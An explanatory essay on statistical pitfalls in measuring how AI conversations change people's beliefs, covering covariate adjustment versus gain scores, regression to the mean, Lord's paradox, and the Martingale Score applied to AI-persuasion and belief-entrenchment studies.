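Hause Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), ran experiments before elections in three countries. (Winston Lin, who proposed the interacted regression, is a different person.) In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), talked with an AI that argued for one of the two, and then rated their preference again. The researchers randomized which candidate the AI supported and whether the conversation was about policy or personality. The experiment had no untreated arm, so the estimated effect is the difference between the pro-Trump and pro-Harris arms.

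*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* used a regression that included the arm, the prior preference, the topic and every interaction among them, with robust standard errors. Standardizing the prior preference centred it, as Winston Lin's method requires. The arms differed by 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). In the peer review file, two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, suggested that the model might be overstuffed and asked for a simpler one with only the arm, the prior preference and their interaction. Random assignment made the topic unrelated to the arm, so dropping the topic should hardly change the average effect.

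Without the prior ratings, the confidence interval for this effect would have included zero, because the standard error would have been about 1.8 points instead of 0.44. Preferences between the two candidates were so stable that the regression explained 93.8% of the variance in post ratings, which implies a pre/post correlation of about 0.97. At that correlation, covariate adjustment and gain scores would both reduce the variance of the estimate to about 6% of what post ratings alone would give.

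Lin and colleagues also report the average change within each arm in Canada and Poland, so we can compare covariate adjustment with gain scores. The figures below are for conversations in which the AI could use facts and evidence. Because the arms moved in opposite directions, the difference in gain scores is the sum of the sizes of the two changes.

| Experiment | Difference between arms, covariate adjustment | Change within each arm | Difference in gain scores |
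|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.05 | 4.55 towards Mark Carney; 5.15 towards Pierre Poilievre | 9.70 |
| Poland | 9.94 | 5.24 towards Rafał Trzaskowski; 5.17 towards Karol Nawrocki | 10.41 |

The two methods' estimates differ by less than half a point in each country. With slopes of about 0.9, starting gaps of 3 or 4 points between the arms would be enough to explain the differences, and gaps of that size are not unusual in arms of a few hundred people.

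Neither method shows how much of the total change each AI contributed, as was also true of the conspiracy experiments that had no untreated arm. Both methods also fail to remove any demand effect, which is plausible here because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Supporters and people at the end of the scale

Changes within one arm are harder to interpret when the analysis selects people by their prior preference. Lin and colleagues report that when the pro-Nawrocki AI in Poland had to argue without facts, it caused Nawrocki's supporters to prefer his opponent. Their evidence is a 3.3-point fall in these supporters' ratings within that arm (p = 0.008). Regression to the mean would also lower the ratings of people selected for supporting Nawrocki. If they began at an average of 75 in a sample that averaged 43, a slope of 0.9 would produce a fall of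 3.2 points without any influence from the AI.

The broader finding that facts made the AIs more persuasive is better supported, because it rests on a comparison of randomized conditions. In Poland, removing facts reduced the difference between the pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski arms by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 11.8). Lin and colleagues also report that the pro-Nawrocki AI changed preferences significantly with facts and not without them, but the 7.7-point test is what supports the conclusion.

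Participants also rated how likely they were to vote, and many answered 100. Among Poilievre supporters who started below the median of 99, the average rose by 5.6 points after a conversation with the pro-Poilievre AI, while the average among the rest fell by 0.9. Regression to the mean would push both groups in these directions. Across all Poilievre supporters, voting likelihood was only 1.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Poilievre AI than after talking to the pro-Carney AI (−0.9 to 4.0), with no sign of a larger difference among people who started lower. Most of the 5.6-point rise therefore came from regression to the mean or from an effect common to both conversations. Lin and colleagues attribute the falls in Poland among people who started at 100 to regression to the mean.

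Comparing the arms among people with similar prior ratings avoids this problem. Among Trump supporters in the United States who started below 100, the pro-Trump AI increased the likelihood of voting by 4.0 points relative to the pro-Harris AI. Among those already at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. The ceiling may hide a larger effect on the second group's determination to vote, and no regression can recover it.

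The limits of a rating scale can also make the relationship between prior and post ratings nonlinear. A linear adjustment still gives a valid estimate of the average effect in a large randomized study, but a curve might predict the post ratings better and so make the estimate more precise. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes Winston Lin's regression as a special case of a broader method that allows such nonlinear predictions.

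Slopes can also vary widely between narrow groups. Lin and colleagues ran another experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Among 99 strong opponents, the persuasive AI raised support by 14.8 points relative to a control arm, and the slope on the prior rating was only 0.38. They had all started near the same end of the scale, so small differences in their prior ratings predicted little about their final ratings. If the arms' average prior ratings differed by 3 points by chance, gain scores would subtract all 3 from the difference in final ratings, while covariate adjustment would subtract about 1.1. The slope is uncertain in a group this small, with a standard error of 0.29, but the data give little reason to fix it at 1.

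### Measuring how much of the effect lasts

Lin and colleagues recontacted the American participants more than a month later. To measure persistence, they regressed each person's change from the prior rating to the follow-up on their change from the prior rating to the post rating. They interpret the coefficient of 0.34 to mean that about a third of the original effect survived. They also controlled for the prior rating so that the relationship between the two changes would not be a statistical artefact.

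That control doesn't remove the artefact. If nobody's belief ever changes and the errors in all three ratings are independent and equally large, the coefficient is

reliability ÷ (1 + reliability)

which is 0.44 in the running example. Among people with the same prior rating, those with a higher post rating tend to have higher underlying beliefs, so they also tend to give higher ratings a month later. The regression would then report that 44% of an effect persisted when there had been no effect. Lin and colleagues tested their method with simulations, but these contained no rating error in the first two ratings and so could not reveal the problem. Real persistence may have contributed to the 0.34, but the coefficient alone can't show how much.

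Comparing the randomized arms again at follow-up avoids the problem. When Lin and colleagues did this, the remaining difference in candidate preference was 26% of the original and not significantly different from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared treatment with control at follow-up, with many more participants. After a month, GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points in one set of conversations and from 9.0 to 3.7 in another, but both remaining effects were clearly above zero.

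## Comparing groups that were not randomly assigned: Lord's paradox

Many questions about AI and belief involve groups that researchers did not assign. A study might ask whether believers in a conspiracy theory harden more than sceptics after the same chat, whether heavy users of chatbots drift further than light users, or whether people who pick an agreeable chatbot become more convinced than people who pick a blunt one. Such groups usually differ in their average prior ratings, and a larger sample won't remove that gap. Gain scores subtract all of the gap, while covariate adjustment usually subtracts only part of it, so the two methods can disagree about whether the groups responded differently.

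### Lord's two statisticians

The disagreement takes its name from Frederic Lord, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, who described it in a two-page note in 1967. Pearl (2016) quotes the note at length in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*. Lord imagined a university that wants to know how its dining hall food affects students' weight, and whether it affects men and women differently. The university weighs everyone in September and again in June. Individual students gain or lose weight, but the men's weights have the same average and spread in June as in September, and so do the women's.

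One statistician compares the weight gains, finds that they average zero for both sexes, and reports no sign that the diet affects them differently. A colleague uses covariate adjustment and reports that men gain substantially more than women who started at the same weight. Both did the arithmetic correctly. Lord concluded that the data in such studies usually can't show how the groups would have compared if they had started out equal.

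Both findings can be true at once because of regression to the mean. Suppose a man and a woman both weigh 65 kg in September, which is fairly light for a man and fairly heavy for a woman. If weights fluctuate, he is probably a little below his usual weight and she is probably a little above hers. By June, on average, he will have gained weight and she will have lost it, each moving closer to the mean for their own sex.

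### When covariate adjustment invents entrenchment

Suppose a study compares long-standing believers in a claim with long-standing sceptics. It identifies them by something other than the prior rating, such as membership of an online forum. Underlying beliefs average 70 among the believers and 30 among the sceptics, with an SD of 10 within each group. Each rating has an independent error with an SD of 10. Everyone talks with an AI, and nobody's belief changes.

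The average ratings stay at 70 and 30, so the average gain scores differ by 0, which is correct. For covariate adjustment, what matters is the slope within the groups. Error makes up half of the variance there (100 out of 200), so the slope is 0.5 and

adjusted difference = 40 − 0.5 × 40 = 20 points

A researcher would report that believers ended up 20 points above sceptics with the same prior rating, and might conclude that the AI had polarized them. With 100 people in each group, the standard error is only about 3 points, so this false result would look statistically reliable.

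The 20-point difference comes from comparing people whose first answers are unusual for their group. Believers who first answer 50 regress towards the believers' mean and average 60 the second time, while sceptics who first answer 50 regress towards the sceptics' mean and average 40, so they appear to start together and move apart.

This is under-adjustment: the noisy prior rating removes only part of the real difference between the groups. When nobody's belief changes, the part left over is

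false difference = (1 − reliability within groups) × difference in underlying means

The relevant reliability here is the one within each group, which is only 0.5 in this example. The reliability of the whole sample is higher, at 0.83, because the gap between believers and sceptics counts as real variation in belief. A researcher who used that figure might be wrongly reassured.

### When gain scores invent convergence

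If we split the running example into two groups at 50 on the prior rating, regression to the mean narrows the gap between their averages from 35.7 points to 28.5, although again nobody's belief changes. The groups' average gain scores therefore differ by about 7 points, and the groups appear to converge.

Covariate adjustment gives the correct answer this time. With a slope of 0.8,

adjusted difference = 28.5 − 0.8 × 35.7 ≈ 0

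It works because the rating alone determined the group. Once a researcher knows that someone first answered 60, learning that this person is in the upper group adds no information about their belief, whereas learning that they belong to a forum for believers would add a good deal.

The right method therefore depends on how the groups formed. The AI has no effect in any row of the table, so the correct answer is always 0.

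| How the groups formed | Difference in gain scores | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0 | 0 |
| Long-standing believers and sceptics | 0 | 20 |
| Split at 50 on the prior rating | −7 | 0 |
| Long-standing believers and sceptics whose average ratings would have moved from 40 to 44 points apart anyway | 4 | 24 |

People who choose an agreeable chatbot could resemble any of the non-random groups. If they chose it because of a conviction they have held for years, gain scores are the better method. If an app displayed their prior rating and offered an agreeable chatbot to everyone above 50, covariate adjustment is better. But if they had been growing more convinced for months and then went looking for a chatbot that agrees, a change that was already under way would look like an effect of the chatbot with either method.

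### What would have happened without the AI

Two ratings per person can't show which method is right, because different histories can produce the same data. In the example of believers and sceptics, beliefs were stable and the ratings contained error. Suppose instead that the ratings contain no error and the beliefs change. Between the two ratings, events pull everyone halfway towards 50 and add random changes with an SD of about 12 points. The AI also pushes every believer up by 10 points and every sceptic down by 10. The drift alone would take the believers' average from 70 to 60, but the AI brings it back to 70. Every average, spread and correlation is the same as in the first example, but here the AI has entrenched both groups, and the adjusted difference of 20 points is correct. Eriksson and Häggström (2014) point out the same equivalence for test scores in *Lord’s Paradox in a Continuous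 Setting and a Regression Artifact*.

Holland and Rubin (1986), in *Research Designs and Causal Inferences*, resolve the paradox by separating description from causal claims. Both of Lord's statisticians describe the data correctly. To say what the diet caused, each also has to assume what the students would have weighed without it, and the university has no data to test those assumptions because everyone ate in the dining halls. The statistician who compares gains assumes that weights would have stayed the same. The one who adjusts for September weight assumes that June weight would have been a particular linear function of it.

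In a belief study, researchers can often collect the missing data by randomly assigning some believers and some sceptics to a control activity. They can then estimate the AI's effect in each group and compare the two, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with people who leaned in opposite directions. Researchers need the assumptions when they can't randomize, for example because they are studying people's own choice of chatbot.

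Pearl thinks Holland and Rubin give up too early, because researchers often know enough about causes and effects to choose a method. He draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In Lord's story, sex affects September weight, which affects June weight. Comparing gains gives the total effect of sex on weight gain, and adjusting for September weight gives the direct effect that does not pass through September weight. In Pearl's view, both statisticians are right, but they answer different questions.

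Pearl reaches a different conclusion about Wainer and Brown's later version of the story, in which students choose between two dining rooms and heavier students tend to choose room B. In this version, September weight is a confounder because it affects both the choice of room and June weight, so only the statistician who adjusts for it is right.

In *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing*, Senn (2019) disputes the claim in Pearl's *The Book of Why* that this statistician is "unambiguously correct". Senn argues that the estimate is right only under an untestable assumption, and that its standard error would probably be wrong even then. The standard error could also be wrong if all the believers in a study come from one forum and all the sceptics from another, because the usual formula treats each person as independent evidence, but a single popular post could move everyone in one forum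 at once.

Pearl's diagram of the dining rooms contains no unmeasured confounder, and he acknowledges that both methods may fail if there is one. Belief studies usually have one. A person's underlying belief, which the researcher can't observe directly, is more likely to lead them to seek out an agreeable chatbot than the number they gave on a slider.

### The dispute over gain scores

Kim (2018), in *The Role of Pretest Measures of the Outcome in Causal Inference*, adds the unmeasured cause to the diagram and finds that gain scores can remove the bias it creates. Kim and Steiner published a version of this argument in 2021. In the example, students choose whether to attend a summer maths camp, and their true ability affects both that choice and their test scores before and after the camp. Adjusting for the first test leaves some bias because the test measures ability with error. But if ability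 raises both scores by the same number of points, subtracting the first score from the second removes its influence. Error in the first test does not bias this estimate because it did not affect who enrolled.

The argument fails if parents saw the first score and enrolled children who had done badly. Some of those children scored low by chance and would have improved without the camp. Kim finds no plausible reason why gain scores would be right here, unless the first test contained no error.

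Kim also shows that covariate adjustment can magnify bias from a cause that the prior rating doesn't capture. Suppose people who follow partisan news have prior ratings no higher than other people's but choose the agreeable chatbot more often, and the week's news strengthens their beliefs whichever chatbot they use. Their news habits then bias both methods. If prior ratings explain 30% of the variation in who chose the agreeable chatbot, adjusting for them multiplies the bias by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, because news habits account for a larger share of the differences in choice among people with the same prior rating.

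Kim also lists correlated errors as a problem because they affect covariate adjustment but not gain scores. But they can reduce the total bias. If believers and sceptics remember their first answers, and the errors in their two answers correlate at 0.5, the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the false difference falls from 20 points to 10.

Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2021) take the opposite side in *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, advising researchers to avoid gain scores when estimating effects without random assignment. They simulated the effect of waist size on later insulin levels, with a true total effect of 0.200 on their scale. In one simulation, people's first insulin level influenced their waist size. Covariate adjustment recovered the 0.200, while gain scores gave 0.119. In another, waist size had already influenced the first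 insulin level, and the true direct effect was 0.050. Covariate adjustment recovered that direct effect, but gain scores gave −0.031, which has the wrong sign for both the direct and total effects.

These results are consistent with Kim's. The simulated insulin levels contained no separate measurement error, which suits covariate adjustment, whereas Kim's maths camp has a noisy test and a stable unmeasured cause, which suits gain scores.

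In a comparison of heavy and light chatbot users, the AI may have changed the heavy users' beliefs before the study began, as in the simulation where waist size affected both insulin levels. Suppose both groups once averaged 60, and months of chatting raised the heavy users to 70, where they have stayed. Their gain scores are zero. With a slope of 0.5, covariate adjustment gives 5 points, which matches neither the total effect of the AI (10 points) nor its effect during the study (0). Comparing post ratings would give the right total, but only because the groups started out equal, which the researcher couldn't know without older ratings.

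Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) later included measurement error in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*. In their simulation, the average weights of men and women differed by the same amount at both weighings, and being male had a true direct effect of 6.0 kg on the later weight. Gain scores estimated this effect as 0.0 kg. Covariate adjustment gave 7.8 kg with one noisy first weighing and 7.0 kg with the average of two. When they added physical activity, which depended on sex and affected both weights, covariate adjustment gave only 2.4 kg even with a perfectly measured first weight.

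Tennant and colleagues now accept that gain scores can be right if the groups would have changed equally without the treatment and the treatment had not affected the first measurement. They expect these conditions to be rare outside natural experiments. They also reject the idea that Lord's statisticians asked different questions. They think both methods can address the same question, but that each is prone to bias, usually in opposite directions.

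Eriksson and Häggström also simulated two groups that stay equally far apart, but in their simulation nobody's ability changed and the true effect was zero. Which simulation better fits a study depends on how its groups would have changed if left alone. Over a ten-minute chat, there is little reason to expect believers' convictions to fade without an AI reinforcing them, so a constant gap is better evidence of no effect. Over a year, some fading is plausible, and a constant gap could mean that something has kept the groups apart.

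### Each method's assumption in plain words

Comparing gain scores requires that, without the AI, both groups' average ratings would have changed by the same number of points. As *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) explains, this is equivalent to assuming that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same. Economists call the assumption "parallel trends" and the method "difference-in-differences".

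Whether the equal-change assumption holds depends on the scale. If one group would have moved from 50 to 55 and the other from 80 to 85, the changes are equal in points, but the first group's odds rise by about 22% and the second's by about 42%. A limit at 100 can also stop believers' ratings from rising as far as sceptics', even if the same event moves both groups.

Covariate adjustment requires that, without the AI, people in the two groups with the same prior belief would have given the same average post rating. The prior rating must measure that belief without error, unless the rating itself determined the groups, as in the split at 50. The regression must also correctly specify the shape of the relationship between prior and post ratings.

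Finally, the groups' first ratings need to overlap. In the worked example, only about 8% of the believers first answer below 50, and only 8% of the sceptics first answer above it, so the adjusted difference relies heavily on extending each group's line to ratings that few of its members gave. Tennant and colleagues recommend restricting such comparisons to the range where both groups have data, though the result then describes only people in that range.

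### A false finding about children's arithmetic

Eriksson and Häggström found what appears to be under-adjustment in a 2008 study by Booth and Siegler, which reported that children who place numbers more evenly along a line learn more from arithmetic training. Booth and Siegler tested 105 first graders before training, at the end of it, and again two weeks later. They used regressions to predict the change in test scores from the evenness of each child's number line, adjusting for the first test.

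Both conditions for the artefact were present. Children with more evenly spaced number lines already did better on the first test, and guessing made the scores noisy. Among children with the same first score, those with more evenly spaced number lines had probably been unlucky on that test, so they would tend to score higher on the next one even if they had learned nothing.

Without the adjustment, evenness had no significant correlation with improvement by the end of training (r = 0.07, p = 0.47) or two weeks later (r = 0.03, p = 0.76). With the adjustment, the coefficients were −0.27 and −0.26, where a negative number means fewer errors. Eriksson and Häggström then applied the adjusted analysis to the two weeks after training, when the children received no training. The coefficient was −0.25, so the apparent effect on learning was almost as large in a period without training.

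They also simulated 1,000 studies in which no child's ability changed. The adjusted analysis found a positive link between the trait and improvement in more than 98% of them. On average, the false coefficient was 0.2, which matches their formula:

false coefficient = link between trait and ability × share of first-score variance due to error

Here the link was 0.4 and error made up half of the variance among children with the same level of the trait.

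Researchers studying AI persuasion can make the same mistake when they look for the kind of person whose beliefs harden. Suppose that, in the running example, people who score one SD higher on a questionnaire about conspiracy thinking have underlying beliefs that are 10 points higher on average. Among people with the same questionnaire score, underlying beliefs have a variance of 300 and measurement errors a variance of 100, so error makes up a quarter of the variance in ratings. Even if nobody's belief changes, a regression of the post rating on conspiracy thinking that adjusts for the prior rating will give a coefficient of 2.5 points per SD. Randomizing the chat doesn't remove this coefficient from the AI arm, because conspiracy thinking wasn't randomized. But the artefact should be the same size in the control arm, so subtracting that arm's coefficient from the AI arm's removes it.

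### Checks with earlier ratings

Eriksson and Häggström's analysis of the two weeks without training follows a suggestion by the statistician Gerard van Breukelen. He advised researchers to measure people twice before the treatment, with enough time in between, and run the planned analysis as if the second measurement came after the treatment. Any effect this analysis finds must be false. In the example of believers and sceptics, covariate adjustment would find a difference of 20 points before anyone had talked with the AI.

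The check has to form the groups in the same way as the main analysis. Suppose a researcher splits the running example at 50 on the second of two prior ratings. The upper group averages 64.3 on the first rating, 67.8 on the second and 64.3 after the chat. Its belief appears to strengthen before the chat and weaken during it, although nobody's belief has changed. A fair check splits people by the first rating and measures the change to the second. The upper group's average then falls by the same 3.5 points as in the main analysis, which reveals the artefact because no chat took place between the two ratings.

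Earlier ratings can also help to show whether beliefs are stable but measured with error, or measured without error but drifting. If the believers' and sceptics' beliefs are stable, the first and third ratings will correlate at 0.5 within each group, as the first and second do. If beliefs keep moving halfway towards 50 between ratings, the correlation between the first and third will fall to 0.25.

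With at least three ratings before the chat, researchers can check whether the groups were already moving apart at a steady rate. Suppose the gap between believers and sceptics was 36 points two months before the study, 38 a month before, 40 at the start, and 46 after the chat a month later. A researcher comparing gain scores would attribute all 6 extra points to the AI. But if the earlier trend had continued, the gap would have reached 42 without the chat, which leaves an effect of 4 points.

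The trend might not have continued exactly. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a method by Rambachan and Roth that lets researchers state how far the trend could have departed from a straight line. If the gap could have ended as much as 1 point above or below 42, the effect is between 3 and 5 points, before allowing for sampling error. Researchers still have to justify the 1-point limit.

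Additional earlier measurements don't guarantee a better answer. Kim cites a review of 12 studies in which adjusting for earlier scores often reduced bias but did not always eliminate it, and another study in which using several earlier scores produced more bias than using one. Even if the gap between the groups was steady before the study, an event during the study, such as a court ruling that believers take as proof, could affect only one group.

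### Correcting for unreliability

If error in the prior rating is the only problem with covariate adjustment, a researcher can correct for it by dividing the slope by the reliability within the groups. In the example of believers and sceptics, the corrected slope is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the adjusted difference becomes 40 − 1 × 40 = 0, the same as with gain scores. Using the whole sample's reliability of 0.83 would raise the slope only to 0.6 and leave a false difference of 16 points.

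Averaging several prior ratings reduces the problem without a formula. With two ratings whose errors are independent, the reliability within groups rises to 0.67 and the false difference falls from 20 points to 13.3. Bringing the difference below 4 points takes ten ratings.

The correction biases the estimate when the researcher formed the groups from the prior rating. In the split at 50, the ordinary slope of 0.8 is already correct. Dividing it by the reliability, also 0.8, raises it to 1 and brings back the 7 points of false convergence. A researcher should therefore determine how the groups were formed before deciding whether to correct the slope.

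### Reporting both estimates

When it isn't clear how the groups formed, a researcher can report both estimates as a range. Suppose the gap between believers and sceptics grows from 40 points to 50 after the chat, and the slope within each group is 0.5. Gain scores give an effect of 10 points, and covariate adjustment gives 30. If either method's assumption is right, the AI widened the gap by at least 10 points. If the gap had stayed at 40, the range would be 0 to 20, and the study could not establish that the AI had any effect.

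*A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (Ding and Li, 2019) gives the theory behind such a range. When the true effect is positive, gain scores overestimate it if the assumption behind covariate adjustment is correct, and covariate adjustment underestimates it if the equal-change assumption is correct. Economists already knew this for linear regression, and Ding and Li show that it also holds without assuming a particular regression model.

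In the linear case, this order applies when the treated group starts lower and the slope is below 1. Covariate adjustment gives the larger estimate for believers because they start higher, as people who choose an agreeable chatbot may. The two estimates differ by (1 − slope) × the gap in prior ratings, so a large difference means that the groups started far apart, that prior ratings predict post ratings poorly, or both.

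*Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences* (2024) extends the result to a hybrid method that matches people on an earlier outcome and then compares their changes. Under the paper's conditions, the hybrid estimate falls between those from matching and difference in differences. If researchers match on the same prior rating used to calculate the change, the result is the same as matching alone, so they need an older rating to learn anything new. In the example of believers and sceptics, matching on an older rating and comparing later changes correctly gives 0, because the error in the older rating doesn't affect either later rating.

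The range should also contain the true effect if the groups formed partly from the prior rating and partly from underlying belief, because the right amount to subtract then lies between the amounts the two methods subtract. It can miss the true effect if both assumptions fail in the same direction. For example, if the gap between the believers and sceptics would have grown from 40 points to 44 without the AI, the two estimates are 4 and 24, although the AI had no effect. Partisan news would also push both estimates up if it hardened the beliefs of people who chose the agreeable chatbot. The range isn't a confidence interval, because it leaves out sampling error, so each estimate needs its own confidence interval.

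## Testing whether change depends on the starting belief

A chatbot can entrench people without moving their average belief. If it pushes believers up by 5 points and an equal number of sceptics down by 5, the average effect is zero, and researchers will find the entrenchment only if they check whether change depends on starting belief. The obvious test is to plot each person's gain score against their prior rating. If the points slope upwards, people who began high tended to rise and people who began low tended to fall.

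In a single arm, rating error tilts this plot downwards. An upward error of 10 points in the first answer puts a person 10 points too far to the right. It also puts them 10 points too low on average, because the gain score subtracts the first answer and the second answer has a new error. When nobody's belief changes, the result is

slope = −error variance ÷ variance of prior ratings

In the running example this is −100 ÷ 500 = −0.2. The correlation between gain score and prior rating would be about −0.32 (p < 0.001 with 200 people). A researcher could easily mistake this for strong evidence that the chat had moderated extreme views.

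The small Lucid study that Costello and colleagues ran without a control arm shows how this can mislead. Belief fell by 12.3 points among the 57 people who began at 90 or above, and by 11.0 points among all 101 participants, so the other 44 must have fallen by about 9.4. Regression to the mean could account for this gap of about 3 points, so it doesn't show that the firmest believers were easier to persuade. If the two groups began about 21 points apart, measurement error alone would make the firmer group fall by 4 points more at a reliability of 0.8.

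Plotting the gain score against the average of the two ratings removes the tilt if nobody changes and the error is equally large both times. But suppose a chat in the running example changes beliefs by random amounts, with an SD of 10 points and no relation to where anyone started. The second ratings would be more spread out than the first, so the plot would slope upwards by about 0.1 and the chat would appear to have entrenched people's beliefs.

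### Comparing the slopes of the two arms

Regression to the mean produces the same downward slope in a randomized control arm, so subtracting that arm's slope from the AI arm's corrects for it. In Winston Lin's interacted regression, this difference is the coefficient on arm × prior rating, whether the outcome is the post rating or the gain score. Lin included the interaction to improve the estimate of the average effect, but here it is used to estimate how the AI's effect varies with the starting belief.

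Suppose the chat moves every underlying belief in the running example 10% further from 50, which is a true slope of +0.10. The slope of the ratings is (0.10 × 400 − 100) ÷ 500 = −0.12 in the AI arm and −0.20 in the control arm. The difference is +0.08, which is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of 0.8, so dividing it by 0.8 recovers the true slope. Measurement error therefore shrinks a real difference between the arms but doesn't create a false one, because a true slope of zero would give a difference of zero at any reliability.

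An 80% chance of detecting this difference in slopes requires about 920 people per arm, compared with 113 for a 5-point average effect. Detecting the same chat's influence by comparing signed extremity would take about 1,450 per arm, so the slope is the more efficient test when beliefs move in proportion to their distance from the midpoint.

The extra slope has to be read together with the average effect. Suppose a chat lowers ratings by 10 points on average, with an extra slope of +0.08. People who first answered 80 end up 7.6 points lower than they would have without the chat, and people who first answered 20 end up 12.4 points lower. Both groups moved toward disbelief, so only the sceptics became more entrenched. Reporting only the positive slope might suggest that both groups had.

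Measurement error can still make the slopes differ between arms if the two activities affect participants' memory of their first rating differently. Costello and colleagues gave their debunking AI each participant's prior rating, which the AI might mention. If such reminders made the errors in the two ratings correlate at 0.5 in the AI arm but not in the control arm, the slopes would be −0.10 and −0.20 respectively. The difference of +0.10 would look like entrenchment even though no belief had changed.

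The upper limit of the scale can also make the strongest believers seem harder to persuade than they are. Suppose a chat lowers everyone's conviction by 20 points. Someone whose conviction would put them at 95 on an unlimited scale records an average fall of 18 points, but someone at 110 records a fall of only 10 because their first answer was capped at 100.

### Debunking at different levels of belief

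In their 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues tested whether debunking stopped working on the most committed believers. A straight line could miss a sudden drop near the top of the scale, so they used generalized additive models, which fit smooth curves. A model that let the curve for prior belief differ between arms fitted significantly better than one that used the same curve for both (p = 0.022). They describe the effect as varying with prior belief in a U shape.

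Because this test compares the arms, ordinary regression to the mean can't account for the result. But the variation was small, and letting the curves differ explained only 0.2% more of the variance. The article also reports a change in AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes complicated models, of −3.25 for prior belief and +3.12 for the importance of the theory to the participant's worldview. If both changes were calculated by subtracting in the same direction, AIC favours the simpler model in one of the two cases, even though both tests were significant. The published curve also predates the corrections to the dataset, and a result with a p-value of 0.022 is more vulnerable to such corrections than the large average effect is.

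The researchers also fitted a linear regression with many possible influences on the effect. Only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently predicted its size. A straight line fitted to a U-shaped curve can be nearly flat, so this result is compatible with the curved model, but the evidence for a link with prior belief depends on that model.

The result supports the modest claim that, among people who already believed a theory, the effect of debunking varied somewhat with how strongly they believed it. It can't show whether the two sides of an issue move apart, because everyone in the analysis began at 50 or above. Testing that would require including sceptics as well.

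Rating error also blurs the curve. In the running example, people who first answer 100 have underlying beliefs that average 90. If a chat lowered beliefs by 15 points but didn't affect anyone whose underlying belief was above 90, it would still lower the average rating among people who first answered 100 by about 7.5 points, because half of them have underlying beliefs below 90. The blurring would be milder in a sample of firm believers, but a smooth curve could still hide a small group that didn't move.

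A second measure of commitment is how important people consider the theory to their worldview. The debunking worked less well on those who considered it important. At the highest level of importance, the estimated effect was 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a substantial one.

### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues turned the slope into a test of rationality. Their Martingale Score is the estimated slope in

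later belief − earlier belief = constant + slope × earlier belief + residual

From a Bayesian's own point of view, their beliefs form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim but expects to be 75% sure on average after thinking further already has a reason to be 75% sure. The average change should therefore be zero at every starting belief, so the slope of change against starting belief should also be zero. He et al. interpret a positive slope as entrenchment.

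They applied the score to beliefs that language models express while reasoning, and their results include no data on users. Six models answered forecasting questions, considered debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and judged whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. They encouraged the models to think critically in one condition, told them to argue only for their existing view in another, and gave neither instruction in a third. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

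When the models reasoned step by step (chain of thought), 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and instruction had positive scores, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. A score of 0.103 means that if one starting belief is 10 percentage points higher than another, the next change is on average about 1 point higher. The three negative scores all came from judging papers under the instruction to argue for the existing view, where one would expect entrenchment to be strongest.

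When two copies of a model debated each other on forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero also tended to make less accurate predictions. This is some evidence that the score detects a real failing, although He and colleagues did not find the same relationship for paper decisions. They suggest that future work apply the score to people using AI systems. That work would need to account for rating error, which their proof leaves out.

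### How noise biases the score

If errors are independent of belief and of each other, the slope from noisy ratings is

(covariance of true change and belief − error variance) ÷ (belief variance + error variance)

This formula gives the Martingale Score of −0.12 in the AI arm of the running example above, even though the chat truly entrenches people, with a slope of +0.10. The score would be positive only if the true slope exceeded +0.25. A researcher with one prior rating per person and no control arm would wrongly conclude that the chatbot was making its users' beliefs more moderate.

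Economists have had the same problem when testing whether people's expectations are rational. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) points out that the direct test rejects rationality even for rational people if their reported beliefs contain an arbitrarily small error. A large sample makes this worse because it gives the test enough power to detect the bias.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, published a correction in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, which they were using to look for bugs, had noticed the bias, although its proposed solution did not remove all of it. Their correction uses the belief from one step earlier as an instrument:

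corrected slope = covariance of latest change and previous belief ÷ covariance of current and previous beliefs

As with duplicate ratings, the correction works because the error in the instrument does not appear in the change.

To test the correction, Akke and colleagues simulated an agent that searched for a hidden target and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They then added noise to the beliefs it reported. Over 300 simulated searches, the ordinary slope was −0.0352 (95% confidence interval −0.0406 to −0.0301), close to the −0.0397 the formula predicted. The corrected slope was +0.0021 (−0.0029 to +0.0068). Errors can't be fully independent of belief near 0 or 1, because a reported belief can't go below 0 or above 1, so the researchers repeated the test with more beliefs near those limits. The corrected slope was still close to zero, at +0.0003.

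### Belief movement and uncertainty

The same work corrects a second test, which Augenblick and Rabin developed. With beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1, the test uses two quantities:

movement = (later belief − earlier belief)²

uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

For a Bayesian, expected movement (the squared change in belief) equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p) for a belief p. In the earlier example, a user who is 70% sure consults a source that is right 80% of the time and moves to about 90% or 37%. The expected movement is 0.067. Expected uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.210 to 0.143.

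Excess movement is average movement minus the average fall in uncertainty. It is positive when beliefs tend to move back towards 50% and negative when they tend to move away from it. A tendency towards entrenchment therefore gives negative excess movement but a positive Martingale Score.

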